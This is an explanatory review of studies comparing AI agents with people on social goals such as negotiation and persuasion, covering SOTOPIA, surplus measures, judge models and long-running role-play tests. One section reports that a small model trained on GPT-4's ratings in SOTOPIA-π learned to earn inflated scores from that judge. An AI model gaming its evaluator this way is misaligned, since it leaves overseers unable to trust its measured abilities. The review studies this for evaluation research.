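# Comparing AI agents with humans on achieving social goals in cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive scenarios

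## Social goals and how people and AI agents are compared on them

Experiments that compare AI agents with people on social goals give both the same role in the same encounter and measure how close each comes to achieving the goal. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues presented the first broad test of this kind in *SOTOPIA* (2023). In one of its scenarios, the owner of an antique chair has set it out on a patio for $100, and a visitor is interested. The seller is privately told to sell it for $90, and the visitor is privately told to buy it for $80. The two exchange messages until they agree or one of them walks off. Either a person or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the visitor, with the same background and private instruction.

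A language model on its own only continues text. It becomes a language-model agent, or AI agent, when someone gives it a role or a goal and lets it act over several turns. Writers on AI safety often reserve "agent" for more independent systems. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, handles tasks whose steps may go wrong, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent in a social scenario, such as one playing a visitor on a patio, only needs to read, reply and recognize when to stop.

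A model often takes part in an encounter through extra software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and code that let a model plan, remember and act. In a bargaining experiment, the scaffold may be just two prompts, one that makes the model keep notes on what the other side seems to want and another that makes it choose a tactic before it replies. Any score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, and the same model can do better or worse when researchers change only the scaffold.

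A social goal is one that a party can reach only through what another party says, does or accepts. For example, buying a chair for $80 is a social goal because the seller has to accept the price. Working out what the chair is worth may help the buyer, but it isn't a social goal in itself.

### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive scenarios

Social goals differ in how much one party's success helps or hurts the other's. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research survey, places situations on a spectrum by how closely the parties' payoffs align.

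Social scenarios range from cooperative to competitive. In a cooperative scenario, all parties gain from the same outcome, as when two friends who have lost each other in a railway station describe over the phone what they can see. In a competitive scenario, one party's gain is the other's loss, as when two siblings both want the front seat. Mixed-motive scenarios cover the wide range in between, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Zhou and colleagues give the example of sharing a blanket with a friend. Both would like a pleasant evening, but one wants to stay warm and the other wants some room.

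These labels describe payoffs, not manners, so the siblings may be polite to each other and the friends in the station may be shouting.

Pure competition is rarer than it seems. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 possible games, and the great majority involve some common interest. Pure competition is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by cooperating, even if only against the third.

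### What a deal is worth: surplus and fallback value

Researchers can measure success in a sale exactly if they know what each side would have had without the deal. Suppose a second-hand desk is for sale. A shop sells the same desk for 100, so the buyer will pay at most 100. A dealer has offered the seller 80, so the seller will take no less than 80. A party's fallback value is what it gets if the talks fail. Negotiation researchers call the option behind that value (here the shop or the dealer) the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

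A party's surplus from a deal is *u* − *b*, where *u* is what the deal is worth to that party and *b* is its fallback value. If the desk sells for 95, the buyer is 5 better off than at the shop and the seller is 15 better off than with the dealer, so their joint surplus is 20. In *PieArena*, a test built on business-school negotiations, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the joint surplus the total pie and each side's fraction of it the pie share. In this example, the buyer's pie share is 25 per cent and the seller's is 75 per cent.

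You couldn't tell any of this from the price alone. A buyer who pays 95 saves only 5 if they could have paid 100 elsewhere, but 55 if their only alternative cost 150. Reaching a deal isn't always a success either. If the dealer had offered the seller 110, no price would have suited both sides, and the right result would have been no deal. An agent that agreed anyway would have failed, even though the deal would still add to a count of completed deals.

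If a seller will accept no less than 80 and a buyer will pay no more than 100, every unit the buyer saves within that range is a unit the seller loses. Zhu and colleagues therefore class haggling over a single price as zero-sum. It is not strictly zero-sum, because failing to agree would forfeit the 20 units of surplus and leave both worse off, so the two share an interest in reaching a deal even as they compete over the price.

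Negotiating over a second issue, such as the collection date, can increase the joint surplus. Suppose the seller is about to move house and would pay 12 to have the desk gone this week instead of next month, while collecting it this week would cost the buyer 4 in van hire. Early collection then raises the joint surplus by 8, from 20 to 28. If they also lower the price to 89, the buyer's surplus is 100 − 89 − 4 = 7 and the seller's is 89 − 80 + 12 = 21. Both do better than before, although the buyer still gets 25 per cent of the surplus and the seller 75 per cent.

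Finding the early date is value creation, and getting a larger share of the 28 is value claiming. A negotiator can be good at one and poor at the other, so a careful study scores them separately. Zhu and colleagues measure value creation by dividing the joint surplus a pair reached by the maximum it could have reached. The pair that settled on 95 and never mentioned the date would score 20 out of 28, or about 71 per cent, regardless of how well either of them haggled.

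The two skills also conflict. To find the trade, the seller has to reveal that the date matters, and the buyer can then offer 70 for early collection. The seller would still gain 2 by accepting, but the buyer would gain 26. In *Expanding the Pie*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, the negotiation scholar Michael Wheeler warns that 70 per cent of a small pie may beat half of a slightly larger one. In the desk example, 70 per cent of 20 and half of 28 are both 14.

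### Who plays against whom

The same sale can bring together four kinds of pair, and each kind answers a different question.

The human baseline is the result that human participants get on the same task, in this case two people playing the game. Without it, we can't tell how good the agents' score is. A pair of agents that finds 24 of the 28 units may be remarkable or mediocre, depending on how many units people find with the same instructions and number of messages.

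Pairing an agent with a copy of itself shows how much value such agents create together. Zhu and colleagues use the term mirror-play for any pairing of like with like, whether two people or two copies of a model. Comparing human pairs with model pairs is a natural way to measure differences in joint surplus, but it cannot show whether people or models bargain harder. The two shares in each pair add up to the whole surplus, so the average share is always one half, however hard the pair's members bargain.

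Researchers use cross-play, which pairs different models with each other, to find out which model claims more in a negotiation. The resulting ranking includes no people, so it doesn't show whether any of the models, even the highest or lowest ranked, would beat an ordinary human negotiator.

Researchers can learn how an agent copes with human habits, and how people treat it, only by pairing it with people. An agent that does well with other agents may not do well with humans. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites self-driving cars that dealt well with other autonomous vehicles but had trouble with assertive human drivers, who might inch forward at a junction. Even when a person and an agent interact directly, their scores can be hard to compare if their roles differ. If the agent sells and the person buys, the difference between their scores reflects both skill and any advantage of the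 seller's role. A cleaner comparison has a person and an agent each play the same role, opposite the same sort of buyer.

### Success, conduct and likeness

Suppose the seller got 95 for the desk by falsely claiming that another buyer was coming at noon. One study might record the seller's surplus, 15 out of 20, another might record the lie, and a third might test whether human sellers invent rival buyers about as often. These studies measure, respectively, success at the goal, the conduct that led to it, and likeness to human behaviour, and a high score on one doesn't imply a high or low score on the others.

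Some studies examine outcomes and behaviour separately. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) has one research question about performance, measured by the surplus that people and agents reach, and another about how they trade to reach it. Zhu and colleagues likewise separate payoffs from a behavioural profile, which covers, among other things, lying, arithmetic errors, and deals that leave a party with less than its fallback value.

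How closely an agent behaves like a person is the measurement that readers most easily mistake for success. An agent that bargains far better than people do would suit a company that wants to buy desks cheaply, but not a researcher who wants agents to stand in for people in a simulated society. In SOTOPIA, raters score goal completion separately from believability, which means that a character behaves naturally and in keeping with its described personality. Because believability scores depend on raters' impressions of what people are like, comparing agents with records of real people doing the same task gives stronger evidence of likeness, when such records exist.

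In cooperative scenarios, success belongs to the group, so the final outcome does not show who was responsible for it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, describe a model that finishes its own part of a task but ignores a struggling teammate, so the team fails. They run each task three times: with the model alone and given all the facts, in a team where nothing goes wrong, and in a team where one member creates a problem. They score a model only on tasks it solves alone, which makes lack of ability a less likely explanation when the team fails.

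A formula can score the sale of the desk, but not the evening under the blanket. It can only partly score the sale of the chair, because $90 and $80 are targets and the instructions give no fallback price. If the two settle on $85, each misses by $5, and somebody has to decide how successful that is. Researchers may ask human raters, but they often use a judge model, a language model that reads the transcript and scores the participants. A judge model is inexpensive and can work without breaks, but its scores may be biased, so studies limit its role or check its scores against people's. Zhu and colleagues don't tell their judges which model is speaking. Wu and colleagues have judge models label single messages, for instance as complying or challenging, and use ordinary code to score the final result. The labels still have some influence on that result, because a scripted teammate's next line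 depends on them.

### Why a multiple-choice test cannot replace interaction

A much simpler way to examine social understanding is to ask questions about it. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, Jordan wants to tell Tracy a secret and leans towards Tracy. The question is why, and the correct answer is to make sure that no one else can hear. Such tests have a fixed answer key, cost little, and let researchers give people and models the same questions.

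These tests also make the task easier by supplying the relevant facts, leaving out the irrelevant ones, and including the correct reply among the options. At the patio, nobody lists the options. The visitor has to notice that the seller keeps mentioning the weather, guess that the chair must be gone before it rains, and use that guess without giving offence. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, distinguish the reader of a story, who is a third-person observer, from a party to a conversation, who is an active participant whose words change what the other person thinks next. Conversations also have to be scored differently, by measures such as whether the participant reached the goal rather than by the share of correct answers.

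Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what a partner will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that partner. It measures functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the reward the best possible response would have earned and the reward actually earned.

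Their illustration is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays rock a hundred times in a row. A player who predicts "rock" as the next move gets full marks on a test that only asks questions, even if that player keeps choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, this player averages zero points per round. Always playing paper would earn one point per round, so the player's regret is one point per round.

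Testers assume that a person who can predict a partner's behavior will use that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unjustified for language models. Some psychologists doubt that observation and participation are so closely related even in people. On the "second-person" view described in *On the relationship of online and offline social cognition*, understanding others relies partly on practical know-how and works differently when one interacts with them than when one watches them.

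Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about safety questionnaires, in which a model reads a short scenario and reports what it would do. An agent built on the same model receives a long, messy stream of information, chooses actions without a list of options, and has to deal with the results of its earlier actions. They grant that their evidence is preliminary and that how well answers predict actions remains an open question. Until that is settled, questionnaires cannot replace observing what agents do.

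Question tests still have one good use, which is diagnosing why an agent does badly with a partner. Asking the agent what the partner will do next helps show whether it misread the partner or understood the partner correctly but failed to act on that understanding.

Social interaction has no fixed right answer. Zhu and colleagues point out that in negotiation the two parties settle the outcome between them, so no model can memorise the right reply, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. This dependence on the opponent also makes scores difficult to compare across experiments. A seller who takes 15 of the 20 units from a timid buyer had an easier task than one who takes 15 from a stubborn buyer.

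## Everyday scenarios played as roles: SOTOPIA

Zhou and colleagues wanted SOTOPIA to cover a broad range of social situations, so they gave it 90 scenarios and 40 characters to play them. Testing agents only on haggling would show little about how they would settle an argument over a playlist. The scenarios include sales, road trips, and a last conversation between two prisoners before one of them is executed. For each scenario they drew five pairs of characters, making 450 tasks. In 2023, models played all 450, and people played 20 of them.

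### An episode from start to finish

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, drafted the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues prompted it with short situations from older datasets, including SocialIQA, and with listings from the classified-ads site Craigslist. They corrected the drafts by hand and threw out a tenth of them.

Each character has a name, an age, an occupation, a personality, a set of values, a decision-making style, one publicly known fact and one secret. How much a player can see of the other character's profile depends on the relationship between the two characters. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact, and strangers see nothing. No player sees the other character's goal.

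The profiles matter because the same request can call for different tactics with different people. For example, someone may want a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Pointing out that texting is rude may work if the partner values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing that it hurts.

The two players take turns. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture or facial expression, take a physical action, do nothing, or leave. Everything happens in text, so players describe gestures and physical actions in writing. An episode ends when a player leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people normally finish most of the tasks within it. A model is given only a prompt with the scenario, its character and the conversation so far, which is close to what a human player sees on the screen.

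In the chair sale, the buyer's goal is $80 and the seller's is $90, so no price satisfies both, however well the people or models negotiate.

Chance partly determines whether a sale has such a gap. In another scenario, the seller asks $650 for a new phone. The buyer's target of $454 comes from the Craigslist data, but a program sets the seller's target by picking a random markup and dividing the asking price by one plus that markup. A markup of about 6.6 per cent produced a target of $610, which is $156 above the buyer's. A markup of 50 per cent would have produced $433, and any price from $433 to $454 would then have met both targets. The instructions for these sales also offer a bonus for beating the target and set a penalty for missing it badly, so the buyer has a reason to try for less than $454.

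### Seven scores and a judge

After the episode, a rater gives each player seven scores. Zhou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 do the rating, with the same instructions. The two right-hand columns below show the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human raters' scores, first for characters played by models and then for characters played by people. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

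| Dimension | Range | What the rater assesses | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour is natural and fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the player learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 |
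| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the player gave away a secret or hidden intention | 0.22 | – |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the player's standing improved | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the player broke norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the player gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |

A player can only lose points on secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and decency as a baseline. This lowers the maximum overall score, a plain average of the seven, to 40 divided by 7, or about 5.7. An overall score of 3.8 can therefore look low even though it is about two-thirds of the maximum.

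The instructions for human raters illustrate the scales with examples. A relationship score of 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends, and −5 is for people who will never speak again. Winning a pizza is worth about 1 point of material benefit. A serious crime scores −10 on social rules, while continuing a negotiation after it has become impolite lowers the score only slightly.

The human raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of 235 applicants, 43 passed a qualifying test. Each of the 222 episodes had two raters. Only 42 of the episodes had a human player, so the right-hand column is based on far fewer episodes than the one beside it. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how closely any judge model's ratings could match theirs.

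Goal completion is the only dimension on which GPT-4's scores agreed well with the human raters' scores both when people were playing and when models were. On believability and money, the agreement was noticeably worse when people were playing. Using GPT-4's scores to compare people with models is therefore reasonable for goal completion but questionable for most other dimensions. Zhou and colleagues also tried Llama-2, an open model from Meta, as a judge, but its correlation with the human raters on goal completion was only 0.24.

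Two raters' scores can be highly correlated even if one rater tends to score higher. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4, as a rater, differed from the human average, it was more likely to score above it than below. For goal completion, GPT-4 gave the older GPT-3.5 an average of 6.45, while human raters gave it 5.19, though they rated a smaller sample that left out the weakest model. The gap was smaller for GPT-4's own performance, which it rated 7.62 on average and people rated 7.30.

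### Choosing the hard tasks

Testing human players takes time and money, so Zhou and colleagues had people play only SOTOPIA-hard, a subset of difficult tasks. They defined a task's difficulty as the gap between the best score that any of the models might plausibly get and the worst score that GPT-4 might plausibly get. They estimated the best score as a model's average plus three standard deviations and the worst as GPT-4's average minus three standard deviations, keeping both within the limits of the scale. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from one attempt to the next.)

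Suppose GPT-4 averages 5 on one task, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best model averages 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate of the best plausible score is 10, the estimate of GPT-4's worst is 2, and the difficulty is 8. On a second task, GPT-4 is itself the best model, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are 9.5 and 6.5, and the difficulty is only 3. On a third task, GPT-4 averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are 10 and 1, and the difficulty is 9. The third task counts as harder than the first, although GPT-4's average on it is higher, because the formula rates a task as hard when GPT-4's scores vary widely as well as when they are low.

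The 20 tasks with the largest gaps became the hard set for the human study. Other models also struggled with them, so they aren't hard only for GPT-4. But nobody looked for tasks on which people do badly. If people and GPT-4 were equally good over all 450 tasks but struggled with different ones, a test made up of the tasks GPT-4 struggled with would still show people ahead. The study could therefore show that people beat GPT-4 in some everyday scenarios, but not that they would in everyday scenarios generally, and there is no human baseline for the full set.

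Some tasks may have entered the hard set because GPT-4 happened to play them poorly, but this is less of a worry because the human study used new conversations, which that bad luck would not affect.

### People and GPT-4 on the hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The human players, whom they call annotators, typed into a chat window and didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. These are the average scores for goal completion:

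| Player | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person, with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person, with a person | 6.15 | 6.05 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, people did significantly better than GPT-4 whether their partner was GPT-4 or another person. "Significantly" means that a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the players were equal.

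The fairest comparison is between the first row and the last, because in both the player faces a person. People scored 1.30 points higher than GPT-4 when GPT-4 rated the conversations, but only 0.80 higher when humans did, and the difference in the human ratings was not significant. The only significant difference in the human ratings, 6.53 for people against 5.25 for GPT-4, comes from conversations between the two, so part of it may be due to GPT-4 being easier to bargain with than a person. People scored higher in both sets of ratings, so they probably were better at these tasks, but with so few conversations the size of their lead is uncertain.

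GPT-4 rated its own play 4.85, lower than the 5.25 human raters gave it, so this study shows no sign that GPT-4 scored itself generously.

The three groups scored similarly on most other dimensions, but people lost more points than GPT-4 for breaking social rules. With GPT-4 as judge, people received −0.60 when they played with GPT-4 and −0.10 when they played with each other, while GPT-4 received 0. Human raters gave −0.70, −0.45 and −0.38, in the same order. None of these differences from GPT-4 was significant, but the direction makes sense, because someone who keeps pushing after the other side has said no may win more and also seem ruder.

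### How people got more

Zhou and colleagues attributed the gap to habits they noticed in the transcripts. In the phone sale, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, exactly its target. A seller who wants $610 won't accept that, so any concession takes the buyer above the target. A human buyer in the same sale heard the seller ask $650 and then $620, complained that a private sale comes without a shop's warranty, questioned whether the phone was really new, and offered $400. If each buyer had then met the seller halfway from $620, GPT-4 would have paid $537 and the person $510. In practice, according to Zhou and colleagues, people often agreed on a price below $454.

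GPT-4 also compromised early. When two characters had to agree on what music to listen to, it proposed that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. Splitting the difference is polite, but in both this scenario and the chair sale it leaves a character with half of what they wanted.

GPT-4's third habit was to rephrase its partner's point before answering, which communication researchers call active listening, while people usually just answered. GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words a turn and people 16.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had made the model overly helpful. That is plausible, but the word counts don't show that rephrasing lowered GPT-4's goal scores, and the episodes limited the number of turns but not their length.

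These explanations come from reading examples, not from counting how often each habit occurred. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a count for two newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a SOTOPIA scenario where the agent wants to buy an item for about $14. In ordinary conversation, with or without private reasoning before each reply, the two models still showed the habit seen in 2023, opening below $14 in just 2 of 60 episodes.

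Chen and colleagues then changed only the scaffold. Models are now trained extensively to use software tools, where they take an action, look at the result and plan the next step. The new scaffold presents conversation in the same way, with each remark as a tool call and the partner's reply as the tool's output. It also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which ordinary chat software often drops between turns. With this scaffold, the same two models opened below $14 in 10 of 30 episodes. All ten ended in a deal, at prices between $14.50 and $16, with average goal scores of 8.0 for Qwen and 8.2 for DeepSeek. In ordinary conversation, both low openings ended with no sale and a score of 3, so a low first offer helped only when the buyer was prepared to raise it.

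In a second scenario, the agent invites someone on a weekend trip and the other person declines. No version of either model persuaded the other person to come that weekend. With the new scaffold, the models more often asked about the other person's plans. They also made concrete arrangements for a later trip more often, in 13 of 15 episodes against 6 for Qwen and in 9 against 6 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues chose these two scenarios because the scaffold had raised scores there most reliably, so the examples show how it can help but not how much it helps on average.

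### What happens when a model trains on the judge's scores

A judge that agrees with people about ordinary models may stop agreeing with them about a model trained to score well with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *SOTOPIA-π* when they tried to teach social skills to Mistral-7B, a small open model.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent new social tasks, play both characters, and rate the conversations for goal completion. They then trained Mistral to imitate the highly rated conversations. Next, the improved Mistral played both characters itself, and the researchers trained it further on the conversations that GPT-4 rated highest. None of the training tasks appeared in the final test, in which every agent had GPT-3.5 as its partner.

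When GPT-4 did the rating, the method raised the small model's goal score across all 90 scenarios from 5.07 to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's own score. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4 gave the small model 5.71 and itself 5.89, a gap of 0.18. Human raters found a wider gap of 0.96 on the same hard scenarios, giving 4.29 to the small model and 5.25 to GPT-4.

GPT-4 overrated the model trained on its ratings by 1.42 points and itself by only 0.64. The overrating grew as training went on. Presumably the small model had learned to produce transcripts that GPT-4 rates highly, as well as how to reach a goal. Human raters also found the model clearly more believable and better at preserving relationships than before training. But Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.71 on models that had not trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it doesn't show that those ratings are reliable for models that have.

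### What models scored in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have since tested newer models on SOTOPIA, and most of the scores below come from two of their papers. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of that time with GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, as both partner and judge. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, as judge. All the figures are goal scores from 0 to 10, and every partner is a model.

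| Model | Partner | Judge | Full set | Hard set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | *SOTOPIA-π* |
| GPT-4o | Itself | GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | *Adaptive Social Learning* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.42 | 6.64 | *Adaptive Social Learning* |
| OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.09 | 6.65 | *Adaptive Social Learning* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.12 | 6.70 | *Adaptive Social Learning* |
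| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.92 | 6.20 | *Adaptive Social Learning* |
| GPT-5.5 | Average over four models | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 8.66 | 7.99 | *SocialRL* |
| GPT-5.5 | Itself | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 8.22 | 6.95 | *SocialRL* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, with reasoning | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | – | 8.19 | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with reasoning | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | – | 8.09 | Chen and colleagues |

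The 2025 results were disappointing for reasoning models, which work through a problem in private before they reply. OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were much stronger than GPT-4o at mathematics, but none matched GPT-4o's 6.97 on the hard set, and each scored below 6 when playing with a copy of itself. *Adaptive Social Learning* concludes from the transcripts that these models lost track of the social goal, made poor use of what the partner had already said, and reasoned in circles.

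By late 2026 that had changed. The results in the bottom two rows of the table come from tests with the same partner and judge as the 2025 tests, so they are the best available measure of progress. Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored more than a point above the best 2025 model on the hard set. Even with reasoning turned off, they scored 7.92 and 8.02, and with the tool-style scaffold they scored 8.66 and 8.41. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o or different prompts, but a difference this large in two unrelated models probably reflects real improvement.

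GPT-5.5's scores varied a lot with its partner. On the hard set, it scored 8.77 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 6.95 with a copy of itself. This is to be expected when goals conflict, as in the chair sale, because a weak partner gives way more easily than an equally good one. A low score in mirror-play may therefore reflect a tough opponent rather than a poor negotiator.

Special training for SOTOPIA has raised a small model's scores well above GPT-4o's, with GPT-4o as the judge. *Adaptive Social Learning* trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which scored 8.06 on the hard set in mirror-play, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. The training rewarded replies that another model rated as progress towards the goal, the same arrangement that misled the judge in *SOTOPIA-π*. Three people who compared transcripts preferred the paper's method to other ways of training the same kind of model.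 They didn't compare the trained model with GPT-4o, so only GPT-4o's ratings support the claim that the small model did better.

### Why scores from different papers don't line up

A SOTOPIA score is hard to interpret without knowing which model judged it. *Adaptive Social Learning* used three judges to score the same trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on the hard set. Claude 4 Sonnet gave it 7.31, GPT-4o gave it 7.85 and Llama-3.1-70B gave it 8.58. This 1.27-point spread is almost as large as the 1.30-point lead that people had over GPT-4 in 2023. All three judges scored this version higher than one trained with a more standard method, so rankings within a study are more reliable than comparisons of scores across studies.

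Paired with itself on the full set, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.91 in *Adaptive Social Learning* but 5.67 in *SocialRL*. *SocialRL* also rebuilt Sotopia-RL, a training method, and reports scores of 6.53 on the full set and 5.09 on the hard set. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports 4.79 and 3.00 under the same name. Differences in the judge, the partner and the training details could each account for part of these gaps.

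The scoring rule also affects the results. Besides the usual scale, *SocialRL* used a strict yes-or-no rule on a separate set of 259 scenarios. To count a goal as reached, the judge had to find a clear agreement or commitment in the transcript, so a polite "that sounds nice" counted as failure. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 reached its goal 69 per cent of the time, averaged over four partners.

One of those scenarios shows how much such a rule can affect the score. Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. In one episode Ethan, played by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, told Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin, played by GPT-5.5, then decided on his own to limit his turns to one minute. The game sped up and the two stayed friendly, but Ethan scored zero because he had never raised the problem. After training, the same model suggested a timer, agreed with Benjamin on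 ninety seconds, and scored one. A rater who asked only whether the game got faster might well have passed both episodes.

### The missing human players

No known study has repeated the human comparison with a newer model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the 2023 result for GPT-4 as the comparison with people. A month later, Chen and colleagues listed human partners among the extensions their work needs. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) compares models with people, but over long series of episodes rather than on the original hard tasks. People still take part as raters. In the *SocialRL* study, for example, three annotators checked 100 of the judge's goal ratings and agreed closely with them.

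The 8.19 scored by Qwen3.8-Flash and the 6.15 scored by the human pairs are not directly comparable, because the tasks, partners and judges differed. The people played 20 tasks, while later teams define the hard set as 70 tasks (14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each). The people played with each other and GPT-4 scored them, whereas GPT-4o was both Qwen's partner and its judge. Such differences can move a score by about a point. With GPT-4 as judge both times, the 2023 GPT-4 scored 4.85 with human partners on the 20 tasks and 5.89 with GPT-3.5 as its partner on the later version of the hard set.

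Still, the newer models have gained more than a point with the partner and judge held fixed, and the human lead in 2023 was roughly one point. Today's best models probably trail those human players by less than GPT-4 did, if they trail at all. Whether they now match or outscore them is unknown, because their SOTOPIA scores come from conversations with other models, and a person who opens at $400 and refuses to change the price may be a harder partner than GPT-4o.

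## Long acquaintance and branching stories: two later role-play tests

SOTOPIA episodes don't build on earlier events, so a player has little to remember. When two friends argue over what music to play, for example, nothing either of them did last month affects the argument. In *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulated societies out of language-model agents, an agent without memory scored 8.85 out of 10 for goal completion on SOTOPIA, while agents with memory scored between 8.90 and 9.17.

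Two studies from 2025 go beyond single episodes, and both include human players. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, by Hitesh Goel and Hao Zhu, puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from SOTOPIA's, hired screenwriters to write branching stories in which each choice determines what can happen next.

### Forty episodes with the same person

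Goel and Zhu kept SOTOPIA's characters, format, and scores for goal completion and believability. GPT-4 drafted new scenarios for each type of relationship, such as friends or strangers, and each pair of characters played 40 of them in random order. Some scenarios recur in a new form. For example, one character may ask the other to give to a charity, then later ask again on behalf of a different one. A friend who has already donated may be harder to persuade.

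The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Before each episode, the agent received a record of every earlier one. In one version of the experiment, the record included the full transcripts, the scenarios and the agent's goals. In the other, it was a 200- to 300-word summary of each episode, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics either character used, and what the agent had learned about the other character. Before the last episode, the summaries totaled at most about 12,000 words. The transcripts were longer but still fit within the models' input limits, so any failure to use them was not caused by missing text.

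GPT-4 acted as judge, and it turned out to be too generous about believability when the history was long. Goel and Zhu therefore gave it eight yes-or-no checks. An agent fails a check if it

- keeps repeating the same sentence or sentiment;
- takes on the other character's personality;
- talks about something unrelated to its goal;
- stays on after the goal is settled;
- recites its private instructions word for word;
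- stalls;
- ignores what the other character has just said; or
- opens abruptly, as if an earlier scene were still going on.

Each failed check costs 5 points, and the score cannot go below zero:

believability = max(initial score − 5 × failed checks, 0)

If the judge first gives an agent 9 and then finds that it repeated itself, the final score is 9 − 5 = 4. If the agent also stayed too long, the sum is 9 − 10 = −1, and the final score is 0. The initial score is never above 10, so an agent that fails two checks always gets 0, the same as one that fails all eight.

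Because the penalty is so heavy, the judge's accuracy matters. For each check, a human annotator reviewed 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed and 50 that it had failed. The annotator disagreed with 72 of the 400 failures, including 17 of the 50 for an abrupt opening. One of the judge's instructions also says to mark an agent that stays too long with a 1, although 1 means a pass everywhere else in the prompt. The believability scores are therefore rough. The goal scores don't include the penalty, so these errors don't affect them.

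### Transcripts, summaries and the five hard scenarios

With full transcripts, all three models became less believable and worse at completing goals as the number of episodes grew. GPT-4o declined most, and its believability dropped steeply within the first few episodes. The agents sometimes pursued a goal from an earlier scenario or confused themselves with the other character.

Summaries largely prevented this decline. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed near the top of both scales throughout, and Llama 3.1 declined much less than before. GPT-4o did best with 300 words per episode, somewhat worse with 50, and worst with 1,000, so too much detail hurt its performance more than too little. The summaries also left the agent less to work out for itself, because the prompt used to generate them had already specified what was worth remembering.

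People scored high throughout, but by this point so did GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Goel and Zhu saw that a player could do well in most episodes by treating each one as new, so they wrote five more scenarios by hand in which the shared past matters. In one, a character at a trivia night needs an answer from a friend on the opposing team who wants to keep it secret. In an earlier episode, the friend had asked the character for help. A human player, who had given hints that time, reminded the friend of the favour and got the answer.

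Another of the five concerns a friendship that has cooled. A human player remembered that the friend loved aerial silks, acrobatics on hanging fabric, and suggested going to a show. The friend agreed to spend time together.

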